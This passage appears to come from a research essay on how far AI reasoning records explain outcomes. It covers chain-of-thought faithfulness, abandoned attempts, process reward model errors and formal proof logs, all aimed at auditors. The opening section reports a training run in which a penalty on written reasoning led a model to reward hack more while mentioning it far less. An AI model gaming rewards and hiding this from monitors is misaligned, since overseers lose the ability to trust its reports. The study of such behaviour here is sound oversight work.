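Training can make a chain of thought less informative, even by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing it as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

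During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent. Someone who monitored the run by counting those words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. The share of reward hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

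A comparison run suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions of hacking, rather than training in general making the model less talkative. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a similar run after the reasoning was no longer visible. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The same problem can arise wherever logs are also used for grading. If a company discards every run whose reasoning looks bad and trains the next model on the rest, it selects for reasoning that looks good, whether or not the behaviour improves, and the next model's logs will be worse evidence of how it behaves. The audit record should therefore state whether any grader, human or automatic, had access to the chain of thought during training. Otherwise, an auditor can't tell whether a log shows no misconduct because the model behaved well or because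 training discouraged it from admitting misconduct.

Young suggests, but did not test, a related explanation for the gap between chains and answers. If training rewards only the answer, a model may learn to leave a suspicious-looking admission out of the answer but keep it in the chain, where the information is still useful for reasoning. This would fit Google's result, since in both cases the admissions disappear from the text that training optimizes.

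### Failed attempts stay in the context

A model generates each word of a chain of thought from everything before it, so a failed attempt remains part of the input to all later reasoning. In tree search, by contrast, the controller can leave a failed branch out of the next prompt.

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) measures how abandoned attempts relate to accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet redrew each chain as a graph of steps and marked the steps that belonged to abandoned attempts. The failed-step fraction is the number of marked steps divided by the total number of steps, so a chain of 16 steps with four in abandoned attempts has a fraction of 0.25. "Failed" means only that the model that wrote the chain gave up on the attempt. A step marked as failed may have been sound, and a chain with no failed steps can still end in a wrong answer.

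One study collected 16 chains per question from each of ten models, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Among chains written for the same question, those with a lower failed-step fraction (the share of steps that belong to abandoned attempts) were more often correct, for every model and on both sets of questions. Because the chains answered the same question, its difficulty couldn't explain the result. The fraction predicted correctness more consistently than the length of the chain or the share of it spent on checking earlier work.

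The fraction also worked as a rule for choosing answers. Picking the chain with the lowest fraction from 64 generated per problem on a 2025 mathematics competition raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points over a random pick. This alone doesn't show that failed attempts do harm, because a model that has misunderstood a problem may well both abandon more attempts and get the answer wrong.

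Feng and colleagues tested for harm directly by editing 240 chains that had ended in a wrong answer. They cut each chain off at the end of a failed attempt and had the model continue from there eight times. They then repeated this with the failed attempt removed, and again with a short summary in its place. The table shows the share of continuations that reached the correct answer.

| Model | Attempt edited | Attempt kept | Attempt removed | Attempt summarised |
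|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the failed attempt raised the success rate by 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that failed attempts bias the reasoning that follows, even after the model has backtracked.

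A weakness of the comparison is that all 240 chains were already known to end badly, and removing the attempt takes the model back to an earlier point. Some improvement might appear simply because the model has less of a failed chain to continue from. Removing an equally long stretch of successful steps would have tested this, but that version wasn't among those compared.

The summaries offer better evidence. For the first failed attempt by GPT-OSS, the "removed" and "summarised" versions start from the same point and differ only by a short note about the failure. That note lowered the success rate from 36.4% to 29.5%, close to the rate with the whole attempt in place. For DeepSeek-R1, the corresponding note lowered it by only about one point. So the effect of a failed attempt depends on the model and on the exact wording in its context. If an agent shortens its context by replacing a failed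 attempt with a summary, an auditor who wants to explain the later steps needs both the original attempt and the exact summary given to the model.

### Steps with almost no effect

Other parts of a chain seem to contribute almost nothing to the answer. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) estimate each step's contribution. They slightly change the numbers in a step, cut the chain off right after it, and prompt the model for a final result. Then they compare the model's confidence in its original answer with and without the change.

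The test runs twice for each step, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in those steps changed too. The second run helps when the same calculation appears more than once in the chain. Changing only one copy may have no effect because the model can still use the other.

The True Thinking Score is the average size of the two effects, whichever direction they go in:

TTS = ½ · (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps changed|)

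Suppose changing a step lowers the model's confidence from 0.90 to 0.86 in the first test and from 0.40 to 0.30 in the second. The score is ½ · (0.04 + 0.10) = 0.07.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it has little effect. Their counts use a cutoff score of 0.005, which means that changing the step moves the model's confidence by half a percentage point on average. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, more than 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a large model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored at or below the cutoff, as did nearly 60% of those written by the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from another large model's chains, accuracy largely held up, but it fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps instead.

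Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were the model checking its own work. In one example, the chain contained a correct check, but after the researchers changed numbers earlier in the chain, the model ignored the check and gave a wrong answer. An auditor who reads "let me verify this" followed by a correct verification can't assume that the verification influenced the result.

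These findings are compatible with those of Feng and colleagues, who found that abandoned text can do considerable harm, because decorative and abandoned steps are different categories. A decorative step can lie on the path to the answer, and an abandoned step can have a large effect.

The tests also measure different things. Zhao and colleagues make the model answer immediately after each step, whereas Feng and colleagues let it continue reasoning. An abandoned attempt may barely affect the model's immediate answer but still lead it to a similar, equally unpromising idea. The True Thinking Score would largely miss that effect.

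Steps with high and low scores are mixed together throughout a chain, and their wording doesn't reliably distinguish them. To cut the decorative steps from a record, someone would have to run the model many times and measure its confidence, because a text log alone isn't enough to identify them.

### What it means for a step to be off the path

Neither of these measures shows whether a step logically leads to the answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) addresses that question. In one of its examples, a model had to find f(0), given that f(x) + f(2x) + f(2 − x) + f(x + 1) = x for every real number x. The model's solution had five steps.

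1. Setting x = 0 gives 2f(0) + f(1) + f(2) = 0.
2. Setting x = 1 gives 2f(1) + 2f(2) = 1.
3. Setting x = 2 gives f(2) + f(4) + f(0) + f(3) = 2.
4. Setting x = −1 gives f(−1) + f(−2) + f(3) + f(0) = −1.
5. From step 2, f(1) + f(2) = ½. Putting this into step 1 gives f(0) = −¼.

The answer follows from steps 1, 2 and 5. Steps 3 and 4 are correct, but the answer doesn't depend on them, so they are off-path. They take up 259 of the solution's 915 tokens.

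Liu and colleagues then measure how much each step depended on the text before it. They compare the model's predictions, token by token, when it can read different amounts of the chain. For each step there are two quantities:

D₁ = Σ KL( p(token | whole chain so far) ‖ p(token | needed steps only) )

D₂ = Σ KL( p(token | needed steps only) ‖ p(token | no earlier steps) )

The model always has the question and the tokens already written in the current step. Another language model identifies the "needed steps", which are the earlier steps from which the current one logically follows. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and the sum runs over the tokens in the step. D₂ is therefore the influence of the needed steps, and D₁ is the extra influence of everything else in the chain. Both are also calculated for the final answer.

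Liu and colleagues add these up over the whole chain and compute two shares of the total. *Inefficiency* is the share that belongs to off-path steps. *Unfaithfulness* is the share that comes from D₁, whether the step is off-path or not. This measure is narrower than the usual meaning of faithfulness because it covers only dependence on earlier parts of the chain.

In the example, step 3 accounts for 14.4% of the total and step 4 for 17.9%, so the inefficiency is 32.3%. Because neither step needs an earlier one, all of this dependence is D₁. Presumably, a third substitution became easier to predict after two in a row.

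The 32.3% measures how much the off-path steps relied on what came before them, not how much the answer relied on those steps. If steps 3 and 4 had influenced the answer directly, that influence would appear in the answer's own D₁. For a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on MATH, D₁ made up only about 3% of the answer's total dependence on the chain. That 3% includes all the text the answer didn't logically need, and only some of that text would be abandoned work.

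The measure can pick up a hidden influence. In a variation on the hint test, the same model received its own earlier answer, along with a statement that an expert considered the answer correct and an instruction not to reveal this. The answer's unfaithfulness on MATH rose from 3.1% to 5.0%. In one case, about the area of a circle, it rose from practically zero to 12.5%, although the written derivation was still valid, had the same number of steps, and contained nothing that would have alerted a reader. But to calculate D₁, an auditor needs the model's probabilities for every possible next token under several versions of the context, which generally requires access to the model itself.

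Unlike Feng and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found that deleting off-path steps made little difference to accuracy. They removed all such steps from each chain and had the model answer again. In eight of ten combinations of model and task, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. The largest change was a drop of 3.3 points, on questions that require combining several facts.

"Off-path" is not quite the same as "abandoned", as step 5 of the example shows. In a part of that step omitted from the summary above, the model tried x = ½ before combining steps 1 and 2, noted that this brought in more unknowns, and abandoned the attempt. The rest of step 5 leads to the answer, so the whole step counts as answer-reaching. A program that removed every off-path step would delete two correct equations and keep the one attempt that the model explicitly gave up.

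### How often a model returns to a branch

An attempt that looks abandoned may only be paused. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the search inside chains written by Qwen3-8B, a small model, on three kinds of puzzle: ZebraLogic (working out who lives in which house from a list of clues), the Game of 24, and PlanBench (finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal).

A language model labelled each step by its function, such as deriving a result, opening a hypothesis or rejecting one. An ordinary program then replayed the labels to build a tree. Because these puzzles are finite, the program could also work out whether a branch was viable, meaning it could still lead to a correct solution when the reasoning model left it.

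| | ZebraLogic | Game of 24 | PlanBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to a viable branch the model had left | 42.9% | 70.7% | 22.0% |
| Returns to a viable branch the model had wrongly rejected | 21% | 18% | 1.5% |
| Tokens off the answer's path, correct chains | 38% | 64% | 86% |
| Tokens off the answer's path, incorrect chains | 52% | 82% | 93% |

In the Game of 24, the model went back to most of the viable branches it had left. It was much less likely to return to a branch it had explicitly rejected, even if the rejection was a mistake. The written reason for a mistaken rejection may then be the only sign of what went wrong.

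When the model resumed work in a branch it had closed, it usually did so without writing that it was reopening the branch (84% of cases on ZebraLogic and 96.5% on the Game of 24). Most of the branches it re-entered this way were dead ends. So a reader can't reliably divide a chain into live and dead parts by looking for phrases such as "this doesn't work" or "going back to". In about 7% of the cases where the model left a viable branch in the Game of 24, the abandoned branch contained the solution the chain eventually used.

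Across the three tasks, 17.7% of the chains that ended in a wrong answer or ran out of space contained a complete correct solution at some point. In the Game of 24 the share was 30.8%, and in just over half of those chains the model went on to give a wrong answer. An auditor reading the full text would see that the model had found the solution and moved on from it, but if the abandoned parts were missing, the chain would suggest that the model never found it.

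The return rates are rough because expert reviewers confirmed only 32% of the steps that ARBOR flagged as leaving a promising line of work too early, compared with 78% of the deductions it flagged as unsupported. The reviewers also needed to see the reconstructed branch, because the text rarely showed whether it was still viable. ARBOR also depends on computing which branches are viable, which isn't possible for most agent tasks, such as writing a report or investigating a fault.

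### What deleting abandoned text would remove

Studies differ on whether abandoned text affects the result. Feng and colleagues found that removing a failed attempt raised the success rate by 8 to 14 points, while Liu and colleagues found almost no change when they removed off-path steps. The results probably differ mainly because only Liu and colleagues worked with chains that already contained a solution. They removed text from finished chains and left the steps that lead to the answer, whereas Feng and colleagues cut the chain off before the model had found a solution. An abandoned attempt can therefore affect whether the model finds a solution but have little effect on the answer it gives once a solution is written down.

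The two studies also differ on whether abandoned work predicts errors. Feng and colleagues' failed-step fraction predicted wrong answers for all ten models, while Liu and colleagues found no consistent link between inefficiency and correctness. Part of the difference may come from the models, since those in Liu and colleagues' study wrote short solutions in a fixed format, typically several hundred tokens long, which leaves little room for false starts. The measures may also matter, because Feng and colleagues' counts steps, while Liu and colleagues' weights them by how much they drew on earlier text. Li and colleagues' results are closer to Feng and colleagues'. In all three puzzles, incorrect chains had a larger share of their tokens off the path to the answer than correct ones did.

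What to keep depends largely on the purpose of the audit. An auditor checking whether f(0) = −¼ is right needs only steps 1, 2 and the end of step 5, and deleting the rest makes the solution easier to check.

To find out why the model reached an answer, or failed to, the auditor needs the whole chain in its original order. The abandoned attempts were in the model's context when it generated the later steps, and Feng and colleagues' results suggest they can change the outcome. Backtracking is also one of the more reliable signs of uncertainty in a chain, so removing it would make the model look more confident than it was.

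Even the full chain is limited evidence of what caused the answer. It may omit a hint that influenced the answer, it may continue long after the answer is settled, and a third or more of its steps may have no measurable effect. These are reasons to treat the text as a record of what the model wrote and to test any explanation drawn from it against other evidence. They don't justify deleting the abandoned parts, because the parts that lead to the final answer have the same limits.

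If the full text is too long to read, a program can label the abandoned passages and hide them without deleting them. These labels are uncertain. When Liu and colleagues compared graphs of the same chains drawn by three language models, the graphs agreed on most links but not all, scoring about 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A wrong label is easy to correct later only if the passage has been kept.

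Deleting abandoned attempts also makes it harder to judge whether an agent selected its result fairly. Suppose an agent analysing a drug trial tries four ways of grouping the patients within a single chain of thought. Three show no benefit, the fourth does, and the agent reports the fourth. If the agent worked out the first three in its text, a log of tool calls may show only the last analysis. If those attempts were also removed from the chain, the fourth grouping would appear to be the only one the agent tried.

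## How far recorded scores and graphs explain the outcome

When a model drops an idea inside a single chain of thought, the only recorded reason is a sentence such as "60, 4 and 5 can't make 24". That sentence may have caused the model to change direction, or the model may have been about to do so anyway. In an external search, the controller drops the same branch because its score of 0.20 is lower than another branch's 0.58. Anyone who has the scores and the selection rule can repeat the comparison.

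But if a language model supplied the 0.20 score, finding out why it produced that number may be as hard as finding out why it wrote a particular sentence in a chain of reasoning. How much the record of an external search explains therefore depends on where its scores came from.

### Where scores come from

The table ranks five common sources by how much a logged score proves about the quality of a branch, from least to most.

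| Source of the score | What the logged score shows | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model rates its own step | The model gave this rating when asked | It may repeat the misunderstanding behind the step |
| A process reward model rates the step | A separate, fixed model gives this text this score | The score may reflect style or length |
| Several attempts vote | This many attempts reached the same answer | The attempts may share an error |
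| A program runs tests | The branch passed or failed these tests | The tests may be incomplete or too strict |
| A formal checker tests a proof | The conclusion follows from the formal premises | The premises may misstate the problem |

The middle of the ranking is debatable. An auditor can recount a vote without access to any model, but the count gives no information about individual steps. Tests are stronger because anyone can rerun them, though they can pass wrong answers and reject right ones. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that unit tests can miss edge cases and that programs for checking mathematics answers often accept only some of the valid ones. A logged failure therefore doesn't prove that the branch was wrong.

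Many search systems rely on process reward models to score reasoning steps. According to *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026), engineers typically build one by adding a small output layer to a language model other than the one doing the reasoning. They train it on reasoning steps labelled good or bad, then freeze it. An auditor with a copy of the frozen model can confirm that a logged score is genuine, but the score doesn't show what in the step led the model to give it.

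The same score can also mean different things in different systems. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models from two families. Skywork's models estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, so the score after the last step is the chain's score. Qwen's models detect the first error, so the lowest step score is used instead. If three steps score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, the chain gets 0.8 under Skywork's method and 0.3 under Qwen's, and a system that averages the steps would log 0.67. The record should therefore include the step scores, the scoring model's version and how the system combined the scores.

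### Good branches with bad scores

A scoring error does the most obvious harm when it makes the controller drop every branch that could have led to the answer. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how often this happens in a beam search that kept eight of 64 candidates at each step. The scores came from a model trained to estimate whether a partial solution would end in a correct answer. The researchers had the reasoning model continue each candidate four or 16 times, depending on the benchmark, and counted the candidate as viable if any continuation reached the right answer.

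In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the reasoning model produced at least one viable candidate at some step, but the controller kept none of the viable ones. In the rest, the model failed to produce a viable one. A candidate counts as viable if just one of 16 continuations succeeds, which can happen by luck. Some of these branches may therefore have been weak, but most of the failures still came from selection.

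The same errors reduced the benefit of larger searches. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, search guided by a process reward model found a correct solution over 20 percentage points more often than plain sampling when each method produced one complete solution. With 32 solutions each, it was about five points behind. On the harder MATH problems, it fell behind by nearly 30 points. The experiments used older models with seven billion parameters, so the gap may differ in size for current systems.

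Yu and colleagues could identify the wrongly discarded branches only because they had the text of each one and could continue from it. An auditor with only a log of scores would see 56 low-scoring candidates at every step and could not tell the wrongly discarded ones from the dead ends.

### Scores that respond to the wrong things

In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested whether five process reward models give stable scores to reasoning when it is altered without affecting its correctness. They altered 4,687 solutions, about half with planted errors, in three ways: adding steps that restated earlier ones, reordering steps that didn't depend on each other, and inserting phrases such as "clearly".

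Even before the changes, the scores correlated only weakly with correctness, at 0.10 to 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect match. Reordering lowered the correlation for one model, Math-Shepherd, from 0.38 to about 0.23. Adding restatements raised the Qwen model's score by more than a tenth for 47.6% of solutions. Confident phrases had little effect on the correlations.

Simple arithmetic explains how padding can raise an average. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, and someone adds m restatements with an average score of s, the overall average changes by

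m / (k + m) · (s − r)

Two restatements that score 0.9 raise a four-step solution from 0.6 to 0.7. Nothing about the reasoning has improved.

Human reviewers checked only a sample of the altered solutions and judged 11.3% of the reordered ones invalid. Some of the effect of reordering may therefore be a fair response to reasoning that the reordering damaged.

Tiwari and colleagues found much less sensitivity to style. Rewording a solution or making it wordier changed the score by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases, for both a Skywork and a Qwen model. Part of the disagreement may come from how the scores were combined, because padding can raise an average directly but can raise a minimum only if it changes how the model scores the original steps.

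More seriously, the researchers found that the models missed broken logic. When they paired a solution with an unrelated question, the Qwen model usually still gave the solution a high score, while Skywork's model typically lowered the score by about 0.8. When they inserted false assumptions, the Qwen model gave some solutions the lowest possible score and barely penalised many others.

Training data may bias a process reward model's scores. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that a wrong solution often contains many correct steps before its first decisive error, so most of the training labels are positive and the model tends to score plausible mistakes too highly. Engineers can correct for some biases. *CoLD* (2025), for example, subtracts two amounts from a step's score: a penalty proportional to the step's length and a learned estimate of the reward due to wordy style.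 Systems that make such corrections should log both the original and the corrected score, since the controller may have dropped a branch because of the correction.

### Choosing the best of many

An imperfect score becomes less reliable as the number of candidates grows, because the top-scoring candidate is increasingly likely to be an unusual error. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) work out when this happens by treating the scores of correct and wrong answers as two separate distributions. The system picks a correct answer only if one outscores every wrong answer.

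Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers each follow a bell curve. Correct answers average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers average 3 with a standard deviation of 2. The best of n samples from either curve scores roughly that curve's mean plus its standard deviation times √(2 ln n).

| Samples | Best correct answer | Best wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.1 | 7.3 |
| 90 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
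| 1,000 | 9.7 | 10.4 |

The wrong answers catch up at about

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

samples, where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. Here that is e^4.5, or about 90. The approximation ignores how many samples are correct, so n* gives only a rough scale, not the best number of samples to take.

In this example, a winning score of 10.4 from 1,000 samples deserves less trust than a winning score of 8.1 from ten. An auditor can't see this from the winner alone, but the full list of scores helps. Yano and colleagues estimate the score distributions of correct and wrong answers from unlabelled scores by fitting two bell curves and assuming that the one with the higher mean belongs to the correct answers. They use the estimate to stop sampling early, but an auditor could apply the same method to a finished run. If the scorer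 systematically prefers wrong answers, the assumption fails and the estimate will be wrong.

Pass-or-fail tests have a similar weakness. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that the more attempts a model needs before an answer passes an imperfect check, the more likely that answer is to be wrong. Suppose a set of tests accepts every correct program and 1% of wrong ones. About 1% of the programs that pass are wrong if half of the model's programs are correct, but about two thirds are wrong if only one in 200 is correct. The log records "passed" in both cases, so an auditor needs the number of failed attempts to judge how likely a passing program is to be correct.

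### Scoring steps with a logic solver

A formal check can remove some of the uncertainty about a score. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a model write each reasoning step as premises, any background assumption (such as "a father is a parent") and a conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates the step into formal logic. The Z3 solver then checks whether the premises could all be true while the conclusion is false. If they could not, the conclusion follows.

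Each step gets the score

λ · F + (1 − λ) · V

where λ sets the weight of each part. F is 1 if the premises come from the problem or from acceptable background knowledge and don't contradict each other, and 0 otherwise. V is 1 if the solver proves the step and 0 if it refutes the step or can't read the translation even after several tries. An undecided step gets partial credit.

The controller accepts a step if its score is at least 0.8 and the running average is at least 0.5. Otherwise it backtracks and prompts the model for a new version, including a short account of what failed. After two failed regenerations, it accepts the highest-scoring candidate so that the run can continue. A step on the selected path may therefore have failed the check, so the record should mark every step that the controller accepted despite a failed check.

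Hu and colleagues used questions about US tax law to compare this simple backtracking with Monte Carlo tree search and with beam search, which pruned steps scoring below 0.75.

| Model and method | Correct answers | Steps that failed verification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no search | 60.3% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, backtracking | 73.2% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, beam search | 69.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Monte Carlo | 72.1% | 26.8% |
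| Llama-3.1-8B, no search | 52.9% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, backtracking | 63.6% | 9.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, beam search | 65.4% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Monte Carlo | 64.3% | 13.5% |

Backtracking left the fewest unverified steps for both models, but with Llama the other two methods got slightly more answers right. So the method with the most correct answers isn't always the one whose reasoning is easiest to check. The comparison doesn't show the effect of search order alone, because backtracking also tells the model why its step failed, while the other two methods generate new continuations from the accepted steps.

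Across eight benchmarks, the share of GPT-4o-mini's answers that were correct and had every step verified rose from 21.5% to 46.6%. But for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on the tax questions, the share of unverified steps also rose, from 55% to 68%.

A high score also depends partly on a language model, since GPT-4o-mini both translates the steps and judges the premises. If it mistranslates a tax rule, the solver may prove a conclusion that the law doesn't support. But an auditor can compare the rule with its formal translation, which is a much narrower task than working out why a model rated a step at 0.7. The translation is therefore worth keeping along with the score.

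### Comparing branches where they part

A vote counts the agents' answers but not the reasoning behind them, which is a problem when several agents make the same mistake. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, a system that uses the text of the losing branches to catch such cases.

It cuts each agent's reasoning into short steps and merges steps with similar meanings, so the separate chains become one tree. Where the tree splits, a language model called the auditor receives the shared reasoning up to that point and the next few steps of each branch. It chooses a branch using a list of criteria, such as whether the arithmetic is right and the assumptions have support, then does the same at each later split on that path until it reaches an answer.

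The tests used small Llama and Qwen models in four multi-agent systems, on three mathematics benchmarks and one of general knowledge. Averaged over all of them, AgentAuditor was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 56.3% for a majority vote and 55.8% for an ordinary model judge. The judge did slightly worse than the majority vote even though it had access to more than the vote counts.

The largest differences came where the majority was wrong but at least one agent had the right answer. A majority vote always fails in these cases, but AgentAuditor recovered the right answer in 65% of them on GSM8K and 82% on AMC, a set of competition problems. Nobody can run this kind of check afterwards if the system logs only that an answer won by four votes to one.

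The gains don't show that the auditor's stated reasons are faithful. The auditor is a language model further trained on pairs of correct and incorrect branches so that it relies less on the number of agents behind each one. When several branches survive to the end, it may solve the problem itself and pick the matching answer, so some of the improvement could come from this extra attempt rather than from comparing the branches. Yang and colleagues warn that one early misjudgement can permanently remove the correct line of reasoning, and they offer an option to keep several branches. If the program merges two different steps because it treats them as equivalent, the split between them disappears from the tree, so the original texts should stay available alongside it.

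### Editing the record to see whether the answer follows

A graph of reasoning steps may look like an explanation even if the model didn't use it to reach its answer. One way to test this is to change an entry and see whether the answer changes accordingly. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on tasks where the record fully determines the answer. In one task, a model marks a chemistry answer by filling in a checklist and then states a grade. If the researchers change one item from true to false, they can work out the grade the model should now give by simple addition.

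They use three measures:

- F_ID is the share of cases in which the model's answer matches its own original record.
- F_OOD is the share in which, after an edit, the new answer matches the edited record.
- F_strong is the share in which both hold.

Across 12 models, F_strong averaged about 18 to 23 percentage points below F_ID on three of four benchmarks. When predicting the output of computer code, the largest model, Qwen3-235B, matched its own record in 74% of cases but passed both tests in only 16%. It had apparently worked out the output from the code and made little use of the edited record. Ignoring a false entry can be sensible when the code shows the right value, but it also means the record did not determine the answer.

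In a further experiment with eight models, a separate program computed the answer from the record the model passed to it, and the gap fell below three points in most cases. A search controller resembles that program because it can decide only from the scores and rules it receives. The experiment is the closest available evidence for the main advantage of external search, though it involved checklists and calculations rather than trees of competing branches.

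In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) applied the same test to models trained to write their reasoning as a graph of calculations that a program can run. For this experiment, the models also wrote their own answer after the graph. Supervised training taught a model to imitate reference graphs. Reinforcement training started from a supervised model, which made 16 attempts at each problem and was rewarded for a valid graph, a correct result and an answer that matched its own graph.

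The table gives F_strong, averaged over four small models. iGSM contains computer-generated arithmetic problems and ProofWriter contains logic problems.

| Training | iGSM | MATH | ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt only | 2.1% | 1.7% | 28.8% |
| Supervised | 44.0% | 21.4% | 49.4% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement | 48.2% | 40.2% | 52.4% |

Senatorov and colleagues conclude that editing the graph changes the answer more reliably after reinforcement training, but their detailed figures support a weaker claim. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH, agreement between the answer and the unedited graph (F_ID), which the training rewarded directly, rose from 35% to 88%. The response to edits (F_OOD) rose only from 45% to 47%. On iGSM, F_OOD fell slightly for Llama and rose by about four points for Qwen3-4B.

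On one set of problems, the recorded graphs did not match the written answers. These were GSM8K problems with new meanings for the arithmetic symbols, so that "+" might mean "add the numbers and subtract 2". After reinforcement training, Qwen3-4B's graphs gave the right result under the new rules for 44% of problems, but its written answers were right for only 0.2%. Under the original rules, 42% of those written answers would have been right, so the model was apparently recalling memorised answers. F_strong was zero for all four models, although many of the graphs were correct. An auditor with both the graph and the written answer would notice the mismatch by running the graph.

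Requiring a graph can also reduce accuracy. On MATH, the graph-trained models averaged 19%, compared with 61% for models trained with reinforcement learning to reason in ordinary text. The researchers attribute part of the gap to memorised solutions but also acknowledge that the format suits only tasks that break down into explicit operations.

### The comparison that is still missing

No published study appears to measure the faithfulness of both single chains and tree-search records on the same tasks. Senatorov and colleagues came close by running Tree of Thoughts and ordinary chains of thought on the same problems as their graphs, but they did not measure the faithfulness of those two methods.

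A direct comparison could use one model on puzzles such as the Game of 24, where a program can work out which branches are viable. The model would solve each puzzle twice with the same total number of tokens, once in a single long chain and once as a tree search run by an external controller. Wherever the model or controller drops a branch, the experimenters would edit the recorded reason. They would replace a sentence such as "this can't make 24" with a neutral one in the chain, and raise the branch's score above the cutoff in the tree.

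Before each edit, a reader who sees only the record would predict how likely the search is to return to the dropped branch. The experimenters would then continue the search many times from that point, with and without the edit, and compare the results with the prediction. The accuracy of these predictions would measure faithfulness in the same way for both kinds of record.

The tree's design nearly guarantees that it would do well on this test, because ordinary code acts on the scores, so the experiment would also need to test the scores themselves. The experimenters could plant a misleading hint in the puzzle, such as a professor's preference for one opening move, and check whether it changes the scores and whether it appears in the scoring model's written reasons. They would run the same hint test on the single chain. If the hint changed the scores but rarely appeared in the reasons, the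 tree record would explain the controller's choices, but the original cause of those choices would be as hidden as it is in a chain.

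## When the conclusion depends on the discarded branches

Whether an auditor needs the discarded branches depends on what the agent concluded from its search. Suppose an agent has been working on the Game of 24 and reports three conclusions:

- 4, 5, 6 and 10 make 24, because 4 × 5 + 10 − 6 = 24.
- 1, 1, 1 and 1 can't make 24.
- A new wording of the prompt solves more puzzles than the old one.

A reader can check the sum that makes 24 in a few seconds without knowing what else the agent tried. The conclusion that four ones cannot make 24 is true only if every combination fails, so all the evidence for it is in the discarded branches. The conclusion about the prompt rests on a measurement, and how strongly that measurement supports it depends on how many wordings the agent tried before one scored well.

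Claims that something is the best option also depend on failed branches. "The cheapest route costs £400" means that a £400 route exists and that no cheaper one does. The route itself proves the first claim but is no evidence for the second.

### Proving that a formula has no solution

Logic solvers show exactly what a record of failed branches must contain. A SAT solver (short for satisfiability) takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and looks for values that satisfy it. The formula is a list of clauses, and each clause needs at least one of its parts to be true. Take two variables, a and b, and four clauses:

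1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

Without clause 4, setting a and b both to true solves the formula. Anyone can confirm this by reading the first three clauses, so those two values are a complete certificate. Clause 4 rules out that solution, and each of the other three combinations breaks one of the first three clauses.

| a | b | Clause it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 4 |
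| true | false | 3 |
| false | true | 2 |
| false | false | 1 |

The table proves that the full formula has no solution, but such a table doubles in length with every extra variable. At 20 variables it has over a million rows. A solver therefore rules out whole branches at once. It might start by setting a to true. Clause 3 then requires b to be true and clause 4 requires it to be false, so this branch contains no solution. The solver backtracks and sets a to false. Now clause 1 requires b to be true and clause 2 requires it to be false. Both branches fail, so the formula has no solution.

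Many solvers can write a proof log as they run, usually in a format called DRAT. Each line adds a clause to the formula or deletes one. For this formula the log needs only two lines. The first adds the clause "not a", and the second adds the empty clause, which stands for a contradiction because nothing can satisfy it.

A separate checking program tests both lines. For the first, it assumes that *a* is true, follows the forced consequences and reaches the clash over *b*, so it accepts "not *a*". For the second, it starts from "not *a*" and reaches the other clash.

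If the solver had left out the first line, the checker would reach the empty clause with only the original four clauses, none of which forces a value by itself. It would find no contradiction and reject the proof. A solver can omit steps the proof doesn't need, but the check fails if a necessary step is missing. No similar check detects missing rows in an agent's table of experiments.

The format also allows steps that don't follow logically from the formula, as long as they can't make a solvable formula unsolvable. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) gives an example with four variables and eight clauses. The formula has 16 possible assignments, but its proof has only four lines, of which three add clauses and one deletes a clause. Deletions need no justification, because removing a clause can't create a contradiction.

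### The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem

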